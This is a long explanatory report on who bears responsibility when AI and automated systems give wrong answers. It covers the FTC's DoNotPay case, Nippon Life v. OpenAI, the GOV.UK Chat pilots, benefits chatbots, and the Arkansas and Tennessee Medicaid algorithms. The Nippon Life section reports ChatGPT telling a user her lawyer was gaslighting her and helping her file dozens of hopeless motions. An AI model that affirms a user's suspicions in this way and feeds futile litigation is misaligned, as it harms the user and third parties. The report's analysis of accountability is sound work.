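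Moffatt also had unusually good evidence, including a screenshot of the answer and a telephone conversation in which an employee had quoted the reduced fare. A patient who took the wrong dose would have to show what answer the software gave her, that she followed it, and that the dose rather than her illness made her worse.

### DoNotPay and the duty to have evidence first

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, brought a case against DoNotPay that began with the company's advertisements for "the world's first robot lawyer", which it said could sue anyone at the press of a button. Subscribers paid $36 every two months. The website attributed praise to the Los Angeles Times that came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site for young writers.

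According to the FTC's *Complaint*, if a subscriber who had been assaulted chose the "Sue Now" feature, DoNotPay's chatbot asked for a short phrase about the incident, then produced a half-page letter containing that phrase, a demand for money and a warning about the cost of losing in court. DoNotPay's employees had not tested the quality and accuracy of the documents and advice that most of its legal features produced, and the company had not hired lawyers to test them.

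The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, so the FTC didn't have to find a subscriber who had lost a case because of a bad letter. Its complaint charged that DoNotPay's claims were false, misleading or "not substantiated at the time" it made them. A company that advertises that its software works like a lawyer implies that it has good reason to think so. If it has never checked, it has misled its customers, even if the software later turns out to be good. Moffatt had to prove that the chatbot's statement was wrong, but here DoNotPay needed evidence for its own claims. This rule suits products whose buyers cannot judge quality, because it makes the seller do the checking.

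The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in January 2025, bars it from claiming that its service performs like a human lawyer or any other professional unless it already has "competent and reliable evidence". That means tests or other evidence that qualified people have produced and evaluated objectively, using methods the profession accepts as accurate. The order's examples of professional services include medicine and translation, so the same standard would apply if DoNotPay started selling translated discharge instructions. DoNotPay must also keep any test results that contradict its claims. The order lasts at least 20 years.

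DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and email everyone who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. At the advertised price, that would refund a year's subscription to about 890 people, but it would cover little of their losses if many of them had lost a lawsuit. A spokesperson said the complaint concerned "a few hundred customers" and services the company had long since dropped, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The company had separately agreed to settle a lawsuit by a customer who said some of his documents were too badly drafted to use.

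Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to add to the order. One wanted clear warnings that the legal advice might be inaccurate, and the other wanted audits before and after launch. In its replies, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* (2025), the FTC refused both requests because it considered the evidence requirement sufficient. But that requirement applies only when the company makes a claim, so a company that promises little needs little evidence, even if its users rely heavily on the product. For example, a hospital that hands out a machine translation without commenting on its quality has made no such claim. The FTC's powers also generally do not extend to courts and charities. If they did, Legal Aid of North Carolina would have needed test results before it described LIA as a closed system that avoids hallucinations.

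### Legal information, legal advice and the licence to give it

The State Bar of California, which licenses the state's lawyers, also opened an investigation into DoNotPay in 2021. In June 2023 it ordered the company to stop what it considered the unauthorised practice of law.

Other states have similar bans. The Illinois Supreme Court has defined legal practice to include preparing court papers and, "in general, all advice to clients" on legal matters. In 1841 the court said the licence requirement protected people from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders", as Kalish (2026) recounts in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*. Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services in 1917, after they had begun to compete with lawyers.

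These bans let anyone give general legal information, such as "Tenants in this state have ten days to answer an eviction notice." "Your landlord's notice was too short, so file an answer by Thursday and say so" is advice, because it applies the law to one tenant's case. A printed leaflet counts as information because every reader gets the same words, but a chatbot can start giving advice as soon as the tenant describes her landlord. If the chatbot asks when she got the notice, adds ten days and gives her a date, lawyers could disagree about whether that is advice.

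Whether an answer requires a licence has little to do with its accuracy. Someone without a licence may break the law by correctly answering a question about a particular tenant's case, but may break no law by misstating the general rule.

Andrew Ferguson, an FTC commissioner, voted for the DoNotPay complaint but did not endorse California's view of the company. He doubted that aggressive enforcement of "lawyers' monopoly" would serve the public if a computer system could give accurate legal advice, or if a company honestly advertised something less (Ferguson, 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). That is a reasonable objection to judging software by whether it has a licence, but someone other than the tenant would still have to establish that the advice was accurate.

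### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

A federal court in Illinois is now considering whether these bans apply to ChatGPT. The plaintiff is Nippon Life Insurance Company of America. In January 2024 Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against the company and gave up any further claims. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, but her lawyer told her she couldn't.

Nippon Life (2026) alleges in its 4 March complaint that she gave the lawyer's letter to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT said he was. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case, which the judge denied because "second thoughts" were not a valid reason. She then brought Nippon into a second lawsuit, where she filed 44 motions and similar requests that Nippon says she drafted with ChatGPT's help. One of her other filings cited a case that does not exist.

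Nippon accuses OpenAI of inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement, helping her misuse the courts, and practising law without a licence. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. According to RTÉ, it argues that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that users agree not to rely on ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice. It also argues that a program that predicts words cannot have the knowledge and intent that some of Nippon's claims require. Nippon replies that the relevant intent is OpenAI's, because the company trained the model and monitors its use. Kalish points out that OpenAI praises ChatGPT for improving access to justice while describing it as a mere predictor of words. The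 court had not ruled when he wrote on 9 October 2026, and does not appear to have done so since.

The ruling may depend on details that matter little to users. Illinois lets people represent themselves, but Kalish notes that an unlicensed friend who gave Dela Torre the same help would clearly have broken the law. Nippon sued under an older statute about unlicensed persons, though Kalish considers the 1917 ban on corporations practicing law a more obvious fit. If the court decides that the older statute doesn't cover a company's software, whether the 1917 ban does will remain undecided.

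On 29 October 2025, before the lawsuit, OpenAI changed its terms to prohibit using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. Nippon could present the change as an admission that ChatGPT had been giving such advice, while OpenAI could present it as proof that the company forbids this use. The clause doesn't protect a tenant who hasn't read it, describes her eviction and still gets a tailored answer, but it may make it harder for her to sue.

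The insurer, Nippon, brought the suit. If its account is true, Dela Torre was also harmed, because she gave up her lawyers and spent more than a year on hopeless motions, but she would get nothing if Nippon won. When Nippon filed its complaint, New York legislators were advancing a bill that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue.

### A warning to someone who cannot check

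The notice on AVA, the later notice on MyCity and OpenAI's terms all leave users to check the answers. Such warnings can be a strong legal defence. In *Hedley Byrne v. Heller*, the 1963 English case that established liability for careless statements, a bank escaped liability because it had given its opinion "without responsibility". Rivers thought Moffatt's reliance reasonable because nothing showed that the chatbot was less accurate than the rest of the website. Air Canada might have won if it had displayed a prominent warning that it was.

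A warning can shield a provider from liability even if it prevents little harm. Suppose 100 people get a wrong answer beneath a warning to check important information. Sixty read the warning, 30 of those open the linked page, and 10 of those find the right rule. The other 90 act on the wrong answer. If a court accepts the warning as a complete defence, all 90 lose their claims, including those who had no means of checking.

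Moffatt could have checked by clicking on a link and reading one sentence in English. A warning on the Vietnamese leaflet would give the patient a reason to doubt the translation but no way to check it. She could ignore the warning or throw away a translation that is probably correct.

A more useful warning would tell people what to do. A hospital could print a note in Vietnamese on the leaflet with a number to call, and have an interpreter go over the doses with anyone who calls. A legal aid office could tell a tenant to call before she lets a deadline pass. Both would have to pay for someone to answer the phone. A court weighing such a warning as a defence could reasonably ask whether the person who received it could follow it.

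### Who pays when the vendor made the mistake

An AI system's answer usually depends on several companies. New York worked with the contractor Nuvalence on MyCity and used Microsoft's AI service, while DoNotPay's product relied partly on OpenAI's models. Contracts between these organisations can determine who ultimately bears the loss from a wrong answer.

Suppose a hospital pays a vendor $200,000 a year for translation software, and a patient wins $1 million from the hospital over a wrong dose. If the contract includes an indemnity, the vendor has promised to reimburse the hospital for such claims. But the contract may also cap the vendor's liability at one year's fees, in which case the hospital recovers $200,000 and it or its insurer pays the other $800,000. If there is no indemnity and the vendor has disclaimed any promise about accuracy, the hospital may recover nothing.

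The patient did not sign that contract, so it generally doesn't stop her from suing the hospital. But a low cap on the vendor's liability gives the vendor less reason to prevent the next error and leaves most of the risk with the hospital, which may know much less about the software. A hospital with enough bargaining power could ask for a higher cap, test results in each language, and notice before the vendor changes the model.

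An organisation then has to enforce what it negotiated. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* found that the city had managed both the project and its contracts poorly. The audit covered the whole MyCity platform, on which the city had spent $100 million.

### People who never find out

Moffatt discovered the error because Air Canada's staff refused the refund. A waiter whose employer takes part of his tips may not know that this is illegal, and won't know that a chatbot advised it. He therefore will not sue over the chatbot's answer, whatever the law on negligence or disclaimers.

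This weakens the incentive to test. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 wrong answers, each of which costs someone $650, for a total of $650,000. If one person in thirty discovers the error, and one in five of those sues and wins, the organisation pays about seven people a total of roughly $4,300. Testing that cost $50,000 and prevented every error would save the public thirteen times its price, but an organisation that considered only the damages it might have to pay would save money by not testing. Legal fees and bad publicity are further reasons to test, but they too depend on somebody noticing the errors. Punitive damages can bring what the organisation pays closer to the harm it caused, although courts usually reserve them for deliberate or reckless conduct. Public agencies can face other kinds of lawsuit, including constitutional claims over benefit decisions, but those also require someone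 to discover that something went wrong.

Reporters and regulators can act without waiting for a victim. The Markup found MyCity's errors by asking it questions, and the FTC could act on DoNotPay's lack of testing. The FTC also made DoNotPay tell its customers about the case, which few private lawsuits would do. But customers learned from the required email only that the company had lacked sufficient proof for its advertising. A subscriber who had sent one of DoNotPay's letters would still need a lawyer to find out what was wrong with it.

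## AI assistants for people seeking public benefits

Eligibility for public benefits depends on where people live, who lives with them, and their income, savings and other benefits. An American with a low income may qualify for Medicaid in one state but not in another. A claimant who asks a chatbot whether she qualifies can check the answer only if she knows which rules apply to her and which facts about her household matter.

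If a chatbot wrongly tells someone she qualifies for a benefit, she applies and the agency turns her down. She has wasted her time, but she gets a decision she can usually appeal. If it wrongly tells her she doesn't qualify, she may never apply. The agency makes no decision, so she has nothing to appeal and no reason to think she has lost anything. Suppose 1,000 eligible people ask about a benefit worth £2,000 a year, and 50 of them don't apply because the chatbot wrongly told them they don't qualify. Together they lose £100,000 a year, while the agency handles fewer applications and spends less.

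Big Issue, a British magazine, cites a Policy in Practice estimate that about £24 billion in benefits and other support already goes unclaimed each year because of stigma, complicated rules and people not realising they might be eligible. A chatbot that prompted more people to apply could do a lot of good even if it was sometimes wrong.

### The pilots of GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK is the British government's main website. In 2023, the Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs it, started building GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot to answer questions using the site's guidance. The chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation and covers topics from visas to childcare. Benefits are among the topics people ask about most.

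The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) first had government colleagues try to break its GOV.UK chatbot, then tested it with a dozen users, and in late 2023 invited 1,000 people to try it. Most of those who answered a survey found it useful. But GDS reported in *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) that experts who checked a sample of answers found they were not accurate enough for GOV.UK. In a few cases the chatbot invented information, mostly when a question was ambiguous or inappropriate. Some users also dismissed the risk of mistakes because they trusted the GOV.UK name. GDS kept working on the chatbot instead of releasing it.

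The next pilot began in November 2024 and was for people who use GOV.UK to run a business. Experts from the tax authority, HMRC, helped score the chatbot's accuracy during development, and GDS compared its answers with examples by professional writers, according to *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024). In the pilot, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions. Some got no answer because of how they phrased the question, so GDS changed the chatbot to ask for clarification.

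In 2025 GDS put the chatbot into a test version of its phone app. Over four weeks, 641 people asked 2,670 questions, and GDS reviewed the answers to 1,338 that were within the chatbot's scope. GDS reported in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) that accuracy had risen from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%, and that the chatbot now answered 88% of the questions within its scope.

| Pilot | Users | Survey responses | Found it useful | Satisfied |
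|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023, invited users | 1,000 invited | 157 | Nearly 70% | Just under 65% |
| From November 2024, business users | 10,136 | 576 | Not reported | Not reported |
| 2025, phone app | 641 | 45 | 73% | 64% |

GDS announced in *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (December 2025) that it would release the chatbot based on the last two pilots. It later explained that users had saved time, accuracy had improved, and the system had coped with demand. The safeguards had also stopped all 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into an inappropriate answer. GDS added that the chatbot scored higher on questions about government than widely used consumer assistants, but it gave no figures for those assistants. It also did not say what accuracy the chatbot had to reach before release.

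The chatbot appeared in the app without publicity on 26 March 2026 and officially launched on 14 May. By then more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, and GDS saw the same level of performance as in the latest pilot, according to *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reported that the app had 563,000 registered users that month, who could choose whether to turn the chatbot on. In August GDS still called the chatbot experimental in *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026). GDS had planned to start testing it across the GOV.UK website later in 2026.

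### Why satisfaction did not rise with accuracy

About 65% of users were satisfied in 2023 and 64% in 2025, although the answers had become more accurate. The second survey had only 45 responses, so the true figure for 2025 could have been anywhere from about 50% to 77%, and satisfaction may have risen or fallen. The two surveys also covered different people.

But user satisfaction can change without any change in accuracy. Users notice how long they wait, and the chatbot took 10.7 seconds on average. When GDS simulated faster answers, satisfaction increased. Users also notice when they get no answer, and some wanted an adviser who could look at their own records, which the chatbot can't do. They usually can't tell whether the chatbot has left out a condition. A claimant may be pleased with a false answer that she qualifies until the agency refuses her claim, and disappointed by an accurate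 answer that she doesn't.

GDS counts an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard for published guidance, and many of the "inaccurate" answers dealt with part of the question correctly. At the reported rates, about 79 of every 100 questions within the chatbot's scope get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate or incomplete one, and 12 get none. The 90% accuracy figure is an average across all topics, and GDS does not appear to have published a separate figure for benefits.

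*Developing GOV.UK Chat* (GDS, 2026) lists six criteria for judging the chatbot's answers. Answers should follow the pages that the software retrieved, address the question, be factually accurate, complete and consistent, and not damage the government's reputation. Experts and language models each do some of the grading. No criterion measures how much a mistake would harm the user, so an error about a passport photo could count as much as one about Pension Credit, which tops up the income of poorer pensioners.

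### What outside testers found

*The new GOV.UK chatbot* (LITRG, 2026) describes a small test by the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance for the public. In May 2026 the group asked the chatbot common questions about tax and related payments. The chatbot correctly explained when someone has to report bank interest. But it said that nobody would owe capital gains tax on a house given to a sister, which is not always true.

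In a third question, LITRG asked whether a pensioner with a pension of £33,000 had to repay her winter fuel payment. The chatbot's answer began with a confident "No". That is correct if the pension is her only income, but the £35,000 threshold applies to total taxable income. If she also received £4,000 in rent, her total would be £37,000 and she might have to repay the payment. Further down, the chatbot suggested checking her income against the threshold. A grader who read the whole answer might accept it, but a pensioner who stopped reading at "No" could get an unexpected bill.

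LITRG's results suggested an accuracy below 90% on tax, but it asked far fewer questions than GDS did and covered a narrower subject.

The Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, tested general-purpose models on more than 22,000 artificial questions about public services and compared their answers with GOV.UK. One answer, from OpenAI's small GPT-OSS-20B, was wrong about Guardian's Allowance, a payment to people raising a child whose parents have died. According to the answer, a carer could get the money only if she was the guardian of a child who had died, and receiving other benefits for the child would disqualify her. Carers normally have to qualify for Child Benefit to get the allowance, so a carer who believed the answer might decide not to apply because she met one of the conditions.

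That model is much weaker than the best current ones, and GOV.UK Chat can draw on the official pages. But the institute's questions, such as "How do I apply for Universal Credit?", are simpler than those a claimant with a complicated household would ask.

The existing website is another baseline. *DSIT*, GDS's public record of how the chatbot works, reports that users found the chatbot faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK but about the same as using the site's search box. They found it a better starting point for exploring a subject because it can combine several pages. For example, someone who has just had a baby may need information from three departments without knowing which ones.

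### Who answers for GOV.UK Chat's mistakes

The government's press release for the launch, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, promised "clear, reliable answers instantly". But GDS's terms of use, *GOV.UK Chat* (2025), state: "You are responsible for checking the accuracy of GOV.UK Chat's answers." The terms for the whole app, *GOV.UK app*, exclude liability for users' losses as far as the law allows, including losses of "salary, benefits or other payments". A claimant who lost a year of Pension Credit because of a wrong answer would first have to overcome those terms to recover the loss.

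GDS's Director of Products and Services is responsible for the chatbot. Under "human review" in its public record, GDS says that users can check the linked pages. Under "appeals", it says that the chatbot neither makes decisions nor assists with them. The chatbot cannot refuse a claim, but it does assist with a decision when a pensioner reads in its answer that she is not entitled to Pension Credit and so doesn't apply.

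Before people ask their first question, the app shows three screens that explain the chatbot's purpose, warn that AI can make mistakes, and describe what GDS does with the conversations. People can also leave the chatbot off and use the website or a helpline.

Users get conflicting advice on how much to tell a chatbot about themselves. GDS tells them not to enter personal information, while LITRG recommends giving as many details as possible because the answer depends on them. A claimant has to decide whether her income, her disability or her son's immigration status is too personal to mention. If she leaves out a detail that affects the answer, the chatbot may give her accurate information that doesn't apply to her.

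### A trained worker between the chatbot and the claimant

In Los Angeles, the American company Nava worked with Imagine LA, a charity that works to end family poverty and homelessness, to try out a chatbot for benefits navigators, the case managers who help claimants. Navigators could ask it about programme rules and get an explanation in plain language. Nava decided early in its research that navigators would check its tools' output.

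Unlike the claimant, a navigator has seen many cases, knows to ask who else lives in the home, and can call the agency if an answer looks odd. She can also correct the question, for example by adding that the client's mother pays part of the rent.

Nava's evaluation included a randomised trial and a 14-week pilot. According to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, the chatbot raised caseworkers' accuracy by 40% on average, with the largest gains in the most difficult cases. If unaided caseworkers answered 50 of 100 questions correctly, a 40% rise would bring them to 70.

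But workers are much worse at catching the chatbot's errors. Researchers, including some from Nava, studied how caseworkers dealt with incorrect suggestions and found that these made the workers considerably less accurate. On easy questions, which workers without a chatbot answered best, accuracy fell by two-thirds. Many workers evidently gave wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right. Workers also missed some of the benefit of good suggestions, since their accuracy levelled off as the chatbot's improved.

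Whether the chatbot helps therefore depends on how hard the questions are. In an invented example, the chatbot is right 90% of the time on both easy and hard questions. On easy questions, workers score 90% alone, 97% with a correct suggestion and 30% with a wrong one, so their average with the chatbot is 90.3%, hardly any improvement. On hard questions, they score 40% alone, 80% with a correct suggestion and 20% with a wrong one, so their average rises to 74%. An organisation might do best to use the chatbot only for hard questions, if its workers could tell in advance which questions were hard.

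Workers may also stop using the chatbot. In Los Angeles, use tended to decline over time. Nava found that some navigators checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot the chatbot existed, while others felt they already knew the answer. Some worried about passing on outdated rules and wanted every answer to show when it was last updated.

Nava has since moved on to software that fills in benefit applications while a worker talks to the client. About a dozen staff at the Riverside County Children and Families Commission were using it in a pilot, according to Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers' service delivery* (2026). If the software enters the wrong income and the worker misses it, the agency may reject the application. That is a serious error, but the family will at least receive a decision it can challenge.

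### Spanish unemployment texts in New Jersey

Staff at New Jersey's labour department use a language model to draft Spanish texts about unemployment insurance. Claimants do not use the model themselves. StateScoop reports that staff received the translation assistant in April 2024 and that Spanish speakers make 95% of requests for language help in the state's unemployment cases.

Most of the checking began before the model wrote anything. The state spent more than a year on a glossary of unemployment terms with U.S. Digital Response, a nonprofit that helps governments with technology. Such terms are easy to mistranslate. One Spanish word for "claim", for instance, also means "complaint". Bilingual call-centre agents, who hear which words confuse people, vetted the glossary. The team also tested it with Spanish-speaking workers to make sure they understood the terms, according to U.S. Digital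 Response's *Plain Spanish Glossary of Unemployment Insurance Terms* (2023). The workers were the best judges of whether a translation made sense to them, though they could not tell whether it matched the English law.

Tech Brew (2024) reports that a state employee then oversees what the model produces. The employee can check the translation only if they read both languages well. The federal rule that requires hospitals to use a qualified translator applies to health programmes, so it doesn't cover unemployment insurance. New Jersey's task is still easier than GDS's, because a translator can correct a Spanish form once for the thousands of people who may read it.

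In Route Fifty's *How one state is expanding language access for UI applications* (2024), officials said the glossary and the instructions for the model made translation up to three times faster than starting from scratch. Spanish-speaking residents found "very little difference" between the AI translations and those by human experts. This is useful evidence that the Spanish reads well, but the residents might not have noticed a wrong deadline.

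The New Jersey Department of Labor also reports that more people applied in Spanish and that more of them followed through on their applications. This is better evidence of benefit than a rating, because it concerns what people did. But the state was also rewriting its texts in plainer language and modernising its application at the time, so the model may account for only a small part of the increases. Neither result shows how many errors the drafts contained or how many the reviewers caught.

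Illinois has added the glossary to the machine translation software for its unemployment website, according to U.S. Digital Response. Sharing the glossary saves Illinois a year's work, but any mistake in it would now appear in two states.

### What federal agencies have to test

In September 2026 the US government launched a chatbot, America.gov, with Google as technology partner. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that it draws on more than 29,000 official sources and answers questions about benefits, eligibility, forms and deadlines. For now it only gives information, but the government plans to add applications and renewals from 2027.

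White House Office of Management and Budget memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, governs federal agencies' use of AI. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, defined as systems whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, binding or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety, including their access to important government services. Software that decides who gets a benefit would clearly qualify. An agency could argue that a chatbot that only explains the rules does not, because the official who later handles the claim won't rely on its answer. That argument would be weaker for a chatbot that completed the application.

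Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it under realistic conditions and assess its likely effects in writing. It must then monitor the system, train its operators, ensure that people can intervene, seek feedback from users, and give those affected a way to appeal. The memorandum gave agencies a year, until April 2026, to document that they were doing all this. It sets no minimum accuracy, so each agency decides what result is good enough.

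An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system, but must explain in writing why meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or unacceptably impede critical work. The agency must report the waiver to the budget office and publish a summary, so outsiders can learn that the waiver exists. However, an official of the agency that wants to use the system makes the decision.

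The memorandum does not bind states or charities when they choose their own tools, so New Jersey's labour department and Nava's partners in California could adopt theirs without such an assessment. Even where the memorandum applies, the right to appeal is of little use to someone who never applied for benefits because a chatbot told her not to.

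## Automated benefit decisions in Arkansas and Tennessee

When software decides a claim instead of only explaining the rules, the claimant gets a decision she can challenge. Arkansas's Medicaid program used such software to set how many hours of help at home disabled people received, and Tennessee's uses it to decide who keeps their health coverage. In both states, people who lost hours or coverage sued.

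Neither system used machine learning. People wrote the rules, and the software applied them the same way every time. In principle this makes errors easier to find, because an expert with the rules and a person's data can work out the right answer by hand. But the people who lost benefits had neither the rules nor the data the software held about them, so they could not check the decisions.

### How Arkansas set hours of home care

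Nurses used to decide how many hours of attendant care, such as help with dressing and bathing, each person in Arkansas's programme needed. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, the state introduced an assessment tool called ArPath in 2013, at first only to decide who was eligible. In January 2016 it merged two programmes into one, ARChoices, and began using the assessments to set people's hours as well.

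A nurse still visited and recorded the answers. The software then used some of them to place the person in a "resource utilization group", which determined their hours. Colin Lecher, who investigated the system for The Verge in 2018, found that scoring 3 instead of 4 on a few items could reduce someone's care by dozens of hours a month. When people asked why their hours had fallen, nurses could only say that the computer had decided.

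Seven recipients sued in January 2017, alleging that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. A cut of that size would reduce 40 hours a week to about 23. People with large cuts are the most likely to sue, so the average change across the programme's roughly 8,000 recipients may have been much smaller.

The lawsuit exposed errors that neither the recipients nor the nurses could have found, even when a nurse could see that a client needed more help. Lecher reports that one of the algorithm's designers calculated a plaintiff's result by hand and found that it differed from the software's. The company that installed the algorithm had used a version that failed to account for diabetes. The software also handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which affected hundreds of people and mostly reduced their hours.

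### What the Arkansas courts ordered

A county court temporarily stopped the department from reducing the plaintiffs' hours, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in 2017. It also held that the plaintiffs could sue without first appealing within the department. An individual appeal might have restored one person's hours without revealing that the software miscalculated other people's.

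On 14 May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted a rule allowing it. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reports that he did so because the department had not given the public adequate notice. The ban therefore did not depend on whether the software was accurate or gave people enough care.

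Within days, the department issued an emergency rule that allowed the algorithm without public notice. Griffen suspended that rule and held the department in contempt of court, the Associated Press (2018) reported. The Arkansas Supreme Court later overturned the contempt order. In a dissent quoted by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, Chief Justice Dan Kemp wrote that the department "appears to have circumvented" Griffen's ruling.

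Arkansas could not go back to letting nurses decide, because the federal Medicaid agency had approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. The agency told the state that it "may not use nurse discretion to allocate attendant care hours", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. Two nurses may give different hours to people with the same needs, which supports the agency's position, but a formula that mishandles cerebral palsy will do so for everyone who has it.

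The department then put the rule through the normal process, including public notice, which let disabled recipients tell legislators that their hours had become inadequate. Two health committees recommended rejecting the rule. A legislative panel cleared it anyway, although one of its chairmen said the algorithm was "not the system we want", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care*.

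### The faults in Tennessee's eligibility system

TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid programme, covers about 1.7 million people. In spring 2019 it introduced the Tennessee Eligibility Determination System (TEDS), built by the consulting firm Deloitte. TEDS turns the eligibility rules into a series of if-then steps and, unlike the two systems it replaced, can decide a case without a human.

People who had lost coverage brought a class action, *A.M.C. v. Smith*. After a five-day trial in the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee, Judge Waverly Crenshaw ruled largely in their favour (*Memorandum Opinion*, 2024). He accepted that the system works as intended for hundreds of thousands of people, but found that it had wrongly ended coverage for others.

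Many of the errors involved Medicaid's overlapping eligibility categories, of which Tennessee has more than 40. Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *Federal Judge in Tennessee Sides with Individuals Terminated from Medicaid* (2024) explains that a state has to check whether someone who no longer qualifies in one category qualifies in another. To help disabled people who used to receive Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal cash benefit, keep Medicaid, several categories do not count some of their current income. TEDS could apply these categories only if it had loaded data showing that a person qualified, which it did not do reliably. TennCare did not fix part of the problem until April 2023.

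Michael Hill belonged in one of these categories, but TEDS put him in a different category when TennCare transferred his record. As a result, TEDS excluded less of his income than it should have, calculated that his income was too high to qualify, and began to end his coverage.

DiJuana Davis's family had the same case number in the old system as another family, so TennCare merged the two. TEDS sent her letters to the wrong address and ended coverage for her and her five children when she did not reply. Without coverage, she could not have an operation that TennCare had already approved. When TennCare restored her coverage seven weeks later, she was pregnant and still could not have the operation. Crenshaw found that the operation would have prevented serious complications in her pregnancy.

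TennCare had no way to identify everyone it had put in the wrong household. It relied on those people to appeal or reapply, but some, like Davis, were not getting its letters.

### Who answered for the software

Deloitte designed and built TEDS and still maintains and updates it. But Kimberly Hagan, TennCare's director of member services, had the final say on the design and decides on updates. Another contractor runs the call centre, whose roughly 400 workers are not eligibility specialists.

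The defendant, TennCare's director Stephen Smith, argued that TEDS was designed to consider every category, and that any wrong decisions came from inaccurate data, workers' mistakes or other defects. Crenshaw replied that the errors of the software and the workers "are ultimately TennCare's errors and mistakes". Arkansas's department likewise had to defend its system in court, although a company had installed the wrong version of the algorithm.

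This is a sensible rule for claimants, who cannot tell whether a programmer, a clerk or a federal database caused an error. It does not settle who should pay to correct the software. The plaintiffs sought no damages, and Crenshaw did not rule on what Deloitte might owe Tennessee. That would depend largely on the contract between them, as it does when a hospital buys faulty translation software.

Other states have had problems like Tennessee's. Pradhan and Liss (2024), in *Medicaid for Millions in America Hinges on Deloitte-Run Systems Plagued by Errors*, found that Deloitte-run systems had produced faulty notices and sent Medicaid paperwork to wrong addresses, and that repairs could take months. A state that depends on a contractor for every change has to decide which faults can wait, and people may lose coverage because of a known fault before it is fixed.

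### How notice and appeal are meant to catch errors

The US Constitution requires due process, meaning fair procedures, before a government takes away a benefit to which someone is entitled. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court applied this to welfare payments. For Medicaid, the agency generally has to take these steps:

1. It tells the person in writing, before the benefit stops, what it intends to do.
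2. It gives its reasons and cites the specific rule behind them.
3. It offers a hearing at which she can dispute the decision.
4. It continues the benefit until the hearing is decided, if she appeals in time.

In Tennessee, she has 20 days to appeal if she wants to keep her coverage meanwhile, and 40 days to appeal at all.

This procedure can catch errors because the claimant knows things about her life that the agency does not. If a notice gives her monthly income as $3,000 and she earns $300, she can see the mistake without knowing how the software works. But this works only if the notice includes the information the agency got wrong.

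TennCare notified Patrick Guyton that he no longer qualified because the income limit for "the kind of TennCare Medicaid you get" was $914 a month. His income was above that limit, but the limit did not apply to him because he qualified in other categories with different limits. The notice did not name the category TennCare had used, so comparing his income with the limit would only have made the decision look right.

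TennCare also told people in every notice that it had "looked at you for different kinds of coverage". Hill's sister took this to mean that TennCare had considered the category he belonged in. Crenshaw found the statement misleading because TennCare knew that TEDS could not reliably consider some categories.

Until December 2022, the notices cited a 95-page set of rules instead of the specific rule behind the decision. More than 179,000 people received such a notice. Hagan admitted that federal law required a specific citation, but said other changes to the system had been more urgent. Crenshaw held that the practice violated the Medicaid Act and the Constitution.

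He also ruled against TennCare for leaving out two ways to recover coverage after missing a deadline: appealing late with a good reason, and sending missing paperwork within 90 days of losing coverage. TennCare had left these out because it feared that people would delay, but it gave the court no convincing evidence that they would. Crenshaw did not require TennCare to explain why someone failed to qualify under each of the 40-odd categories, because the plaintiffs had not argued the point.

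### Appeals that never reached a hearing

TennCare's lawyers screened appeals before they could go to a hearing, and closed those in which they saw no "valid factual dispute". Samantha Turner appealed because TEDS had failed to give two of her children the same temporary coverage as their parents. "I don't know what you want me to say, we're eligible," she told the call centre, pointing out that she, her husband and their other child had coverage. TennCare asked for more information. Her husband said the request reached them after the deadline. TennCare closed both appeals without a hearing.

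Turner could not name the faulty rule in TEDS, but she had noticed its effect. Crenshaw held that the screening policy violated the Medicaid Act and the Constitution, because people who believe the agency has made a mistake are entitled to a hearing without first having to identify the mistake well enough to satisfy the agency's lawyers. About 70% of appeals came by phone, and TennCare did not send callers a copy of what the worker wrote down for them.

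The US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee had figures for 88,604 appeals about renewals and lost coverage that people filed on time between March 2019 and October 2022:

| Outcome | Appeals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| TennCare decided in the person's favour without a hearing | 74,629 | 84.2% |
| The appeal went to a hearing | 6,706 | 7.6% |
| TennCare closed the appeal without a hearing or a favourable decision | 5,767 | 6.5% |
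| The person withdrew the appeal | 1,502 | 1.7% |

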